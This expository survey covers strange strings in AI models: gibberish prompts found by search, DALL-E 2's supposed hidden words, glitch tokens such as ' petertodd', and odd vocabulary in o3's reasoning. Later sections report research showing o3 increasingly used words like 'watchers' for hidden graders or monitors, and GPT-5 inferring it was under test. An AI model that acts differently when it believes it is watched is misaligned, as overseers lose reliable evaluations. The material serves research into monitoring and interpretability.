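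The share of padding depends on the model. It was about 4% in OLMo-7B-Instruct and 29% in Pythia-12B.

Unlike the other tokens, the last one could almost never be deleted, and replacing it nearly always destroyed the continuation. It usually connects to what follows in an ordinary way, as an opening quotation mark does to a critic's verdict. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a typical pair in natural text.

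### Substitutes for a token

Next, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in Pythia's training text. They counted a replacement as a substitute if the continuation stayed exactly the same. They found at least one substitute for 76.4% of tokens. The median number of substitutes was 15, but the mean was 303 because a minority of tokens had very many.

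These figures quantify the mixture of keywords and fillers that the substitution test has to separate. Keywords pass the test, though their substitutes are near-synonyms taken straight from English, such as "Iran" for "Tehran", "Irish" for "Ireland" and "then" for "before". Fillers have hundreds of substitutes and don't pass. Digits, word fragments and common surnames could replace them almost interchangeably.

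The four researchers also looked at each prompt with its continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of only 2 substitutes, far fewer than the tokens marked unimportant had. People can therefore partly explain these prompts, at least in hindsight.

Melamed and colleagues had found that replacing single tokens with a special token for unknown text usually changed the answers more for twins than for plain prompts. They had expected a few keywords to drive each twin, with the rest safely replaceable. Two differences in method could explain why their result doesn't match the Pythia experiment's. An unknown-text token is unusual and may disturb the model more than a common word does. Melamed and colleagues also measured changes in the probabilities of many answers, while the Pythia experiment tested only whether the model's single most probable continuation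 stayed the same. A replacement could shift the probabilities noticeably without changing that continuation.

The substitution counts allow a rough estimate of how many strings are equivalent to a given prompt. After deletions, about eight of the ten tokens remain. If the last one is fixed and each of the other seven has 15 substitutes, the number of equivalent strings is

15⁷ = 170,859,375, or about 1.7 × 10⁸.

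The multiplication assumes that substitutions are independent, which the experiment didn't test because it changed only one token at a time. Suppose the correct next token's logit is 1.0 above the next highest, and each of two substitutions reduces that gap by 0.6. Either substitution alone leaves the output unchanged, but together they change it. The estimate also treats every position as typical, although about a quarter of the tokens had no substitute.

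Someone could check this estimate directly, with little compute, by replacing all seven tokens at once in 1,000 random combinations and counting how many still work. If 1% did, the estimate would fall to about 1.7 million strings. The prompt would still belong to a family of related strings, but its tokens would depend on one another much more than words with synonyms usually do.

### Combination and word order

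Some replacements change the continuation slightly, in a way that can make sense. In one prompt about the largest city in Arizona, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the continuation. In another, replacing "feather" with "bands" changed a single bird to a single band.

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether this was a general pattern, using the roughly 3% of cases in which a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation. With a standard measure of similarity in meaning, they tested whether the original and replacement tokens were each closer to the new word or the old one. The replacement token was closer to the new word in 59% of cases, and the original token was closer to the new word in 48%. If meaning played no part, the two figures should be about the same.

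The gap of 11 percentage points is modest evidence that parts of a prompt contribute separately to its effect. It comes from a small, favourable selection of cases, because most replacements either changed nothing or changed much more than one word. It also falls short of the combination test, because nobody in these studies joined two machine-found prompts to see whether the result had the effects of both.

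Token order also matters. The researchers shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuations with the old ones using BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases that is 1 for identical texts. The average score was 0.03. Keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06, so the order of the earlier tokens matters too. This may be partly because shuffling breaks up words that span several tokens. Among pairs of neighbouring tokens that occurred in the training text in either order, the prompt used the more common order 60.5% of the time.

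Melamed and colleagues found that sensitivity to order varied between model families. In every Pythia model they tested, shuffling changed the answers less for nearly all the machine-found prompts than for the matching plain ones. In Mistral-7B the machine-found prompts were usually more sensitive, and in Vicuna-7B there was no clear difference. The Pythia result is consistent with that family's BLEU scores. Shuffling can ruin the exact wording of both kinds of prompt, leaving BLEU near zero for each, while a finer measure still shows a larger effect on one of them.

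### Ordinary prompts behave in much the same way

All these results might reflect a kind of processing that only gibberish triggers. To test this, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the experiments on the original Wikipedia fragments.

| Measurement | Machine-found prompts | Original fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that can go without changing the continuation | About 20% | 61% |
| BLEU after shuffling all tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
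| BLEU after shuffling all but the last | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The difference in the first row is partly due to length, since the fragments averaged 39 tokens and the machine-found prompts had ten. But 95% of the fragments had unnecessary tokens even among their last ten. Deleting these often made a proper sentence read like a telegram, but the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. The last token was even more important in the fragments than in the machine-found prompts. The other tokens again divided into keywords, which had a few related substitutes, and fillers, which had many unrelated ones.

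In the later study, Melamed and colleagues found that in both kinds of prompt, one token typically had far more effect than the others, and it was often a punctuation mark or a noun.

This is the best evidence that machine-found prompts work through the same mechanisms as ordinary text, as inherited structure predicts. It also makes them less mysterious, because if most of a normal sentence has little effect on a model's next few words, a search can keep the parts that matter and fill the other positions with anything. The evidence is limited to exact continuations of a few words, from models with at most 12 billion weights. The similarity is also incomplete, since simple classifiers can use a model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

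### Gibberish as a general instruction

The prompts so far imitate one particular text. Other researchers have looked for strings that improve a model's performance on a whole task. When they pick the best of many candidates, its score can easily overstate its true accuracy. Suppose 160 strings all have a true accuracy of 50% on a two-way choice. If an experimenter tries each of them on 64 examples, the luckiest will score about 67%. The experimenter therefore needs to test the winning string on new examples.

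In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced "Answer:" with random tokens in prompts like "This is a good movie. Answer: positive". They tried 160 random strings on 64 examples and measured the accuracy of the best one on separate test data. The table gives average accuracy over nine classification tasks.

| Text before the answer | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
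| "Answer:" | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| A random string, without selection | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Best of 160 random strings | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Best string from a search guided by a language model | 62.0% | 63.9% |

The gain on new examples means that the strings really differed in their effects. But unselected random strings did worse than "Answer:", so gibberish isn't helpful in general. Successful strings were also common, which is consistent with the many-strings argument. A randomly drawn string beat "Answer:" more than 40% of the time across three ways of generating random text, two of which used a language model. The models are old, and a string that works only as a separator doesn't need to have any meaning.

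A more recent study, *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and longer prompts. It searched for system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's question) that improve the model's answers despite being unrelated to the task. Most were readable stories, such as one about a librarian filing a card. In one experiment, which used a set of difficult four-option science questions called GPQA, the search produced gibberish.

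| Model | Best of seven standard prompts | Readable off-topic prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

To control for selection, Batorski and colleagues used separate questions for the search, for choosing the final prompt and for the final test, and they averaged three runs. However, the test set was small. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 90 questions, for which chance alone moves a score by about five points. Their comparison for the gibberish experiment also lists weaker standard prompts for Llama and OLMo, at 28.9% and 25.6%, although their main results include the better ones in the table. Taking the best of seven standard prompts on the test questions favours those prompts slightly, but correcting for this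 would not make gibberish a success on the two smallest models, and only Qwen3.5-27B shows a clear gain.

That gain may have little to do with the gibberish. The prompts also contain plain English orders such as "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "Final answer:". The experiment cut off every response after 256 tokens, so a model given a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt could run out of tokens before reaching an answer. An order to reply with a single letter avoids that problem. The study does not report the two controls that would settle the matter, one with the English orders alone and another with gibberish that no search had selected.

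The readable off-topic prompts found for OLMo mostly worked poorly on other models and other kinds of task, so they largely fail two of the coherence tests. Batorski and colleagues didn't report the same tests for gibberish, but they did search for both readable and gibberish prompts that would make a model always choose option A without directly telling it to. With Qwen3.5-27B, readable stories that hinted at the idea of coming first led the model to choose A in 99.7% of answers, compared with 56.7% for gibberish.

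## Invented words and glitch tokens in released models

People have also come across strings with odd effects while using released models. The best-known cases, from 2022 and 2023, involve models that have since been replaced. These cases are now mostly of historical interest, but they include the most direct claim that a network has its own vocabulary.

### The DALL-E 2 vocabulary

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, turned captions into pictures. It drew well, but any writing in its pictures was usually garbled. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) tested whether the garbled text had any meaning for the model. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the text from the resulting picture, and typed it back in as a new prompt.

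| Prompt | Pictures | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Vegetables | In some contexts only |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds | Reliably when used alone; sometimes flying insects when combined with a style |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs or pests | About half of the pictures; the rest were mostly other animals |
| The bird phrase, "eating", then the bug phrase | Birds eating bugs | Some pictures |

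The last row is consistent with the two phrases working in combination. If the bird phrase always works and the bug phrase works half the time, about half of the pictures should show both. But the prompt also contains the English word "eating", and birds commonly eat insects, so the bird phrase and "eating" might have produced the same scene without the bug phrase. Replacing the bug phrase with a random string would have tested this, but Daras and Dimakis don't report doing so.

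When Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who disputed the claim on Twitter, added "3D render" to the bug phrase, he got sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. Adding "cartoons" gave him grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Hilton thought most of the associations were chance but agreed that the bird phrase produced birds every time. Daras replied that the vocabulary worked in easy prompts and often failed in harder ones, which is a substantial concession because a word for bugs should still produce bugs when the prompt asks for a cartoon.

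Joscha Bach (2022), another critic, argued that the link between the "secret words" and the text in the pictures was spurious. DALL-E 2 pieced letters together so roughly that it produced different words each time. On this view the words were random strings, and typing in other random strings would have worked equally well.

AI Weirdness' blog post *Reading tea leaves* supports part of this argument with an informal test. The string "wltlttf", which came from an old program for inventing paint colour names, also produced a clear, recognisable set of images when given to DALL-E 2. An image generator has to draw something, so a consistent subject doesn't distinguish a private word from any other string. The post still suggests that the garbled text may not be entirely random. When used as a prompt, text from a picture of breakfast-cereal marshmallows mostly produced images of food, but a label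 from a chart of mammals produced food and grand architecture.

Daras and Dimakis also say that finding reliable phrases took a lot of experimentation, but not how many strings they tried. If one garbled string in 20 happened to give a consistent subject, 60 attempts would yield about three "words". Without that count or a set of control strings, their examples show only that particular strings had particular effects on one version of DALL-E 2. They also could not examine the model's internal numbers, because they had access only through OpenAI's interface.

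Daras and Dimakis found a handful of phrases, only one of which worked reliably. Even "vocabulary", the word in their paper's title, is a generous description. News coverage called the finding a secret language, and their project page also refers to a "DALLE-2 language".

### Made-up words from real fragments

The phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may have produced birds because of its spelling. DALL-E 2 read prompts with part of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and received the phrase as word fragments called tokens. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, pointed out that the phrase shares its first tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. A string that starts like these names and looks like a species name could therefore produce images of birds even if the model had no hidden language.

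Millière didn't test this explanation directly, for example by changing only those first letters. Instead, he built new words and checked whether they had the effects he intended. One method was to join pieces of words from several languages. "Uccoisegeljaros", for instance, combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 drew birds when given it. The pieces did not have to match the tokenizer's divisions, since "oisvogajaro" worked just as well.

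A second method used invented words that copied only the general look of a kind of word. Mock Latin species names produced images of plants and animals, and "Woldenbüchel" produced images of a German or Austrian village. Combining the methods also worked. "Cutiosus adorablensis" produced images of cute mammals, and "watosus swimensis" produced images of animals in water.

He tried some of the words on DALL-E mini, an unrelated model with a different design, training set and tokenizer.

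| Made-up word | Source | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Words for butterfly | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Words for butterfly | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Words for birds | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Words for lizard | Lizards | Houses |
| Beaussoncour | Looks like a French place name | A historic French town | Portraits in a 17th-century French style |

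The failures fit the spelling account too. Millière notes that the houses looked French, as if DALL-E mini had responded to how French the whole word looks rather than to its pieces.

Some of the made-up words could also be combined, with some success, in prompts such as "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling", though the grammar was English. The words are only disguised ordinary language, yet they also partly worked in another model. Millière's evidence is better than the evidence for the bird phrase because he chose each word's meaning before seeing the pictures. However, it consists of sample images, without counts or judges who didn't know the intended meaning.

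The evidence on newer image models is thinner. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a short post by the software company Weaviate, reports that the trick also worked on DALL-E 3. Its example is "cagama gur gerano", supposedly a phrase for a fantasy creature. Almost any strange animal would fit that description, and the post doesn't mention a control string.

### How a token goes untrained

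Unlike the common fragments that make up the invented words, glitch tokens hardly ever appear in the model's training text. They arise because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a common neighbouring pair into a new token. A string repeated thousands of times in one file can therefore get its own token.

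Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, to single files. One file repeated mock Latin to illustrate the longest possible variable names in Java. If developers leave such files out of the model's training text, the tokens stay in the vocabulary but rarely appear in training. Merging short tokens into longer ones also leaves rarely used tokens in the vocabulary. For example, " TheNitrome" remains after it is merged into " TheNitromeFan", a username, but is almost never used on its own.

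Training affects such a token differently as an input and as an output. On the input side, the loss changes a token's embedding only when the token appears in the training text. Many developers apply *weight decay*, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If each step multiplies an unused token's embedding by 0.99999, the embedding has about 0.7% of its original length after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, it stays at its random starting value.

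On the output side, every token takes part in every prediction. A token's output embedding holds the weights that turn the final activations h into its logit. If the network gives a wrong token probability p, one training step of size η changes that token's output embedding by

−η · p · h.

A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct next token, so training only lowers its logit. All such tokens receive similar updates, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction and their logits become very low. This explains why a model can fail at something as simple as repeating one of them. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, so in those models the updates also change what the model receives as input.

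### SolidGoldMagikarp and petertodd

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found these tokens in January 2023 while studying the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The tokens nearest the centre of the whole set included " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat it, it answered "distribute". They then tested all 50,257 tokens, first on a version of GPT-3 and then on ChatGPT, which left 374 that caused trouble. Most were fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics", which it returned as "physics". About 133 were stranger and led to stalling, invented replacements or insults.

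The token " petertodd" received far more attention than the rest. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), Watkins describes adding "immediately" to a request that GPT-3 repeat the token. The model spelled out a sentence about nothing being fair in a world of madness. The string matches the name of a Bitcoin developer, but Watkins stresses that the post is about the token, not about any person.

He then asked one version of GPT-3 which character in various fictional or mythological settings was most closely related to " petertodd", repeating the question 250 times for each setting. The most common answer was usually a villain: Satan in 75 answers about the Bible, Voldemort in 89 about Harry Potter and the Master in 151 about Doctor Who. The association with villains did not fully carry over to another version, text-davinci-003, which gave answers such as the priest Melchizedek for the Bible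 and the android Data for Star Trek.

For some other prompts, Watkins ran controls with text-davinci-003, replacing the token with either "petertogg", a misspelling, or " gmaxwell", a glitch token that probably has a similar origin. The table shows how many answers mentioned AI.

| Prompt | petertodd | petertogg | gmaxwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | About 35% | About 4% | 6% |
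| What do you get if it steers human civilisation? | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |
| Tell me something reassuring about it | About 15% | None | None |

These are the most informative results in the post. Neither the prompts alone nor the fact that " petertodd" is a glitch token explains the answers.

Sceptical readers argued that the phenomenon was an artefact of tokenisation that selective reporting made look meaningful. Much of this criticism is fair. Watkins singled out " petertodd" because of one dramatic reply, and the same prompt wording produced nothing notable with the other glitch tokens. With over a hundred tokens and many prompts, some replies were bound to be dramatic. Many of his later prompts also mentioned a "deity" or an "entity", which makes a grand answer more likely. However, he also published large sets of unselected completions, and selective quotation can't produce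 a difference between 60% and 4%.

The token " petertodd" probably wasn't completely untrained, because some answers about it concerned Bitcoin, which the model could hardly have associated with a token absent from its training data. A related token, " Leilan", shows how a little training text can produce a strong but odd association. Leilan is a dragon-like character in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, and Tell Leilan is an ancient site in Syria. Watkins asked text-davinci-003 500 times to complete "Leilan is the archetype of". The word "goddess" appeared in 93% of the answers and Mesopotamia in 87%, although Mesopotamian mythology has no goddess called Leilan. The model seems to have blended the few contexts in which the token occurred.

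Models also substituted one glitch token for another. Of 2,000 poems that text-davinci-003 wrote when asked about " petertodd", 1,042 mentioned " Leilan" and 12 mentioned " petertodd". One possible reason is that barely trained tokens have similar embeddings, so the model confuses them. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this for GPT-3, because the company never released the model's embeddings.

ChatGPT abruptly stopped reacting to these tokens on 14 February 2023. Watkins at first thought that OpenAI had patched it to avoid embarrassment, but doubts this in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024). A new tokenizer would be enough to explain the change. If it splits " petertodd" into common fragments, the model receives well-trained embeddings and can respond normally. OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-3 models, so researchers can no longer run the missing controls.

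### Counting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo replaced anecdotes with a method that works on any model whose weights are public. It has three steps:

1. Remove tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text, and those that represent only part of a character.
2. Rank the rest by how untrained their embeddings look. Depending on the model's design, the sign is either a very short input embedding or an output embedding that points the same way as those of tokens known to be unused.
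3. Take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. If the token's probability stays below 1% for every prompt, count it as confirmed.

In OLMo v1.7, whose training text is public, the ranking closely tracked how often each token occurred in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. When the third step was run on all 49,575 eligible tokens, the model failed to repeat 191, and 175 of those were in the suspicious 2%. Testing only that 2% therefore finds about 92% of the cases.

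| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | From GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from its training text | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | From GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 70B | Extended from OpenAI's | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | Extended from OpenAI's | 2,047 | 1.35% |
| Gemma 7B | Its own | 800 | 0.31% |
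| Gemma 2B | Same as Gemma 7B | 3,161 | 1.23% |

The first four rows are strong evidence for the mismatch explanation. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. OLMo likewise reused GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, and it has 178 confirmed tokens compared with GPT-NeoX's 10. Mismatch can't be the only factor, since the two Gemma models share a tokenizer but one has four times as many confirmed tokens as the other.

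The method measures whether a model can output a token, not what the model associates with it. A confirmed token may not have associations like those of " petertodd", and nobody has shown that most of them do.

For models with private weights, Land and Bartolo looked for suspicious tokens in public tokenizers and asked the models to repeat them. All of OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of them. GPT-4o had a new tokenizer and new problem tokens, including several that apparently came from Chinese advertisements. Some suspicious tokens caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none that Land and Bartolo tried did so in the Claude 3 models.

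All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts don't measure how common glitch tokens are in models from 2025 and 2026. Developers can still create glitch tokens by reusing a tokenizer or by filtering the training text after building one, and the same test would find them in any newer model with public weights.

### Asking for the meaning of a point between tokens

If a barely trained embedding can have associations, an embedding that belongs to no token might have them too. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Watkins tested this on GPT-J, whose embeddings are points in a 4,096-dimensional space. Most token embeddings lie at a distance of about 1 from their common centre. Watkins picked 100 random points at each of 112 distances from that centre, inserted each point into the gap in the prompt "A typical definition of … is", and had the model complete the sentence.

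| Distance from the centre | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | A person who is a member of a group |
| 1, where most tokens lie | Mostly group membership, with some about power, states of being or the ability to do something |
| 2 to 200 | Much more varied: small, round or sharp things, holes, cloth, metal, royalty, clergy |
| Over 500 | Mostly members of a group with something in common |

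The definitions varied most at distances of about 5 to 10. *1000 random noken definitions*, a companion document, assigns 62.9% of 1,000 definitions from distances between 0.9 and 1.1 to the theme of membership. Watkins suggested that the layers might reflect a primitive set of concepts inside the model, but said he had no explanation for them.

Much of the pattern may come from geometry. In a space with so many dimensions, a random step from the centre is almost always at a right angle to the line from the origin to the centre. The centre is 1.718 from the origin, so a step of length r turns the point's direction by an angle whose tangent is r/1.718, which is about 3 degrees for a step of 0.1, 30 degrees for a step of 1 and 71 degrees for a step of 5. GPT-J applies layer normalisation before each layer's calculations, so mainly the direction matters. The layers therefore receive almost identical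 inputs for points near the centre, which is probably why those points get the same definition.

Normalisation also explains why random points only 0.05 from the *origin* already gave varied definitions, a result that puzzled Watkins. It scales up even very small vectors to full size, so these points became as different from one another as points much farther out.

The direction hardly changes beyond a distance of 20, so it can't explain why the definitions become vague again beyond 500. A possible reason, which Watkins didn't test, is that GPT-J adds each layer's output to a running total that starts with the embedding. If the embedding is enormous, the later additions make almost no difference, so the model can't build up an interpretation of the word.

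In a later control, described in the comments on the post, Watkins asked GPT-J to define an empty pair of quotation marks. Its most probable answer was "A person who is a member of a group." The most common definition is therefore the model's default when the prompt contains no information about the word, though this default depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", GPT-J defined about 90% of the points at a distance of 0.1 as "to be" or "to become" instead.

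Points near real tokens behaved differently. Watkins moved the embedding of " hatred" step by step in one direction. For several steps the model still defined it as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility, then it gave a circular definition, and finally it defined it as a person who is not a member of a particular group. Random directions had the same effect. *Mapping the semantic void III* (2024) studies this decay from many starting points, and *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024) follows the definitions along lines between pairs of tokens. A token's meaning extends some way around it and then gives way to the default. Khashabi and colleagues got much more useful changes from small shifts because they trained the shifts for a purpose instead of choosing directions at random.

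When Watkins gave GPT-3 the definition prompt, it described the glitch token " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a person outside the dominant culture and several others as people who did not belong to some group or religion. These answers closely resemble GPT-J's answers for random points, as we would expect if a barely trained embedding carries almost no information.

*What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) extends the experiment to fifteen other open models from four families, which gave many of the same oddly specific definitions. A reader's comment on it suggests that the model begins with a common form of definition, such as "a person who is not", and then completes it with a common phrase because the undefined word provides no detail to use. The commenter also suspected that the sampling settings, which favoured the most probable tokens, made a few stock phrases look more dominant than they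 were, and proposed checking this by sampling tokens at their actual probabilities. If this explanation is right, the models agree because they learned similar phrases from similar text, and the random points have very little effect on the definitions.

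## Strange text that models write and then read

A language model's own output can move its input away from its training data, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. In ordinary next-token training, the model reads text from other sources. When it generates text, it also reads what it has written, including any mistakes. Some of the runaway answers to near-random strings developed this way.

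Even a small chance of an odd token adds up over a long text. If the chance is p at each token, the chance of at least one in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is about 18% for p = 1/100,000 and n = 20,000. What happens next depends on how well the model recovers. If another odd token follows each one with probability q, the average run lasts 1/(1 − q) tokens, which is 1.1 tokens at q = 0.1 and 10 at q = 0.9. If q rises as the run gets longer, the model may never return to ordinary text.

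Reasoning models have many chances to drift because they write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. The score doesn't depend on whether the working is readable unless the developer adds a separate rule about language.

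### Odd words in reasoning text

The best-known case is OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes an o3 passage that includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another passage, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane and should step back, and then returned to the question.

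*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, describes a less obvious kind of odd word. They compared versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, in five test scenarios. Early versions rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" in their reasoning. Later versions used them more often, and more often to mean something outside the scenario, such as a hidden grader or a person monitoring the model. The sentences still looked fairly normal, so the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this.

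The transcripts from that stage contain some odd phrases, such as "inspect vantage of conversation". The long runs of repeated words seem to have become common only after later safety training, in which OpenAI trained o3 directly on examples of reasoning. So the two kinds of odd text may have different causes.

Some words that o3 often uses in its reasoning, including "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", also appear in the reasoning of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. This is weak evidence that the vocabulary carries over to other models, because GPT-5 could have learned it from training data shared with o3 or from text o3 wrote. People who have read the reasoning of DeepSeek and Qwen models haven't found the same vocabulary.

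Later models' reasoning is unusual in other ways. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Dense jargon may not be a private code, since an expert's notes can also be hard for others to read.

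### Whether a word keeps one meaning

If "watchers" belonged to a new language, it should mean much the same thing wherever it appears. The OpenAI study provides some evidence of this for later versions of o3, which usually used the word to refer to some form of outside oversight. But that meaning is close to the English one, and a person who suspected that somebody was reading their notes might use the same word.

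"Redwood" has moved further from its original use. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the five scenarios that OpenAI studied, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. The name seems to have become a loose label for these subjects.

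These words are therefore used somewhat consistently across contexts, but their new meanings grew out of ordinary ones. Nobody in this study tested whether replacing "watchers" with "graders" changes o3's later reasoning. That test matters because a word can have a consistent meaning to a reader but little effect on the model's answer.

### How useless words could survive

Odd reasoning text may be a shorthand in which a model gives familiar words narrower or richer meanings and so fits more reasoning into fewer tokens. This is plausible for "watchers" and "Redwood" but much less so for ten copies of "disclaim", which use up tokens without adding much information. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* makes this point and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing gave the model a reason to keep writing like a person.

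1a3orn suggests checking whether the odd words follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern of word frequencies found in human languages. A match would be weak evidence that the words form a language, because random typing with occasional spaces produces a similar pattern.

Another explanation is that the odd text is left over from training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that reinforcement learning preserves patterns that went along with success, whether or not they contributed to it. The scoring rule in Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, shows how this can happen. ZAYA1-8B is a reasoning model with 8 billion weights from the company Zyphra. For most of its reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt received a score of

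(r − r̄)/r̄,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average over the 16 attempts. The full method also includes adjustments for length and limits on how far the model can change at once.

Suppose four attempts are correct, so r̄ is 0.25. Each correct attempt scores 3, each wrong one scores −1, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. If "marinade" appears in one correct attempt and three wrong ones, its total is 3 − 3 = 0. If it appears in two correct attempts and two wrong ones, its total is 6 − 2 = 4, and training makes it more probable even if it had no effect on the answers.

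Over many problems, this kind of luck should mostly cancel out. But a word that tends to follow good reasoning will keep appearing in more of the correct attempts, so its advantage won't cancel out. A comment on 1a3orn's post quotes a similar observation from Meta's report on its coding model CWM. Gibberish usually lowered rewards and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later when some successful attempts contained it.

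Odd text might also help a model without meaning anything. 1a3orn suggests that a stretch of nonsense could break up a repetitive line of thought by pushing it further back in the input. Jozdien, a researcher who has studied illegible reasoning, suggests in the comments that each extra token might give the network another pass to compute. GPT-5's reasoning also contains long rows of dots, nearly always in blocks of 16, according to the same comments. The blocks may come from the tokenizer, which often encodes repeated characters as a single token, so they aren't good evidence that the model was counting.

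Finally, the text could be an accident of sampling or of how someone runs the model. These explanations predict different results if an experimenter deletes the odd text or replaces it with neutral filler of the same length.

| Explanation | After deletion | After replacement with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls a lot | Accuracy falls a lot |
| Leftover from training | Little or no change | Little or no change |
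| Useful break or extra computation | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Accident | No change, or a slight gain | No change, or a slight gain |

The deletion predictions for shorthand and leftovers come from 1a3orn, and the other entries follow from the explanations. A small fall in performance would be ambiguous. A model that has always written odd words during training may do worse without them simply because the cleaned-up text is unfamiliar. Jozdien and Schoen both expected removing the words to lower performance slightly.

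### Making a model answer without its reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* tests the leftover explanation on readable text. A model was trained to approve or reject loan applications, with rewards based on a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training, it followed the rule but often wrote about other things, such as the applicant's finances. Andy Arditi, who helped create the task, then made the model start its response with the recommendation, leaving no room to reason first.

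| Condition | Answers that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, instructions that didn't ask for any | 81.3% |

The model could therefore reach most of its answers without writing anything first. The post attributes the remaining loss to the unfamiliar format, which the better result with changed instructions partly supports. But accuracy fell by 18 to 26 percentage points, so the reasoning may also have helped. If the rule approved about half the applications, a model that ignored it would score about 50%, and the fall would be a large part of the gain from training.

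There is also evidence about how the leftovers arose. Reinforcement learning usually made the model mention an attribute such as income more often if mentioning it had tended to go with correct decisions before training, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. How often a topic appears in the reasoning therefore partly reflects whether it happened to accompany success early on.

A reader of the post objected that a penalty for length would remove most useless text. This reasonable objection limits how far the loan result applies to other models. ZAYA1-8B's training, for example, favoured shorter correct answers on problems the model could often solve. The loan model's irrelevant remarks about finances also differ greatly from a string of "illusions", because its reasoning was in ordinary English.

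In an informal test of o3's odd words, a user asked o3 for a new sudoku puzzle and scattered words such as "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions" through the request. The model produced the puzzle without commenting on the words. When the user replaced them with other random tokens, o3 remarked on the word salad, and the tokens visibly influenced the puzzle. Another user reported the same result with GPT-5.

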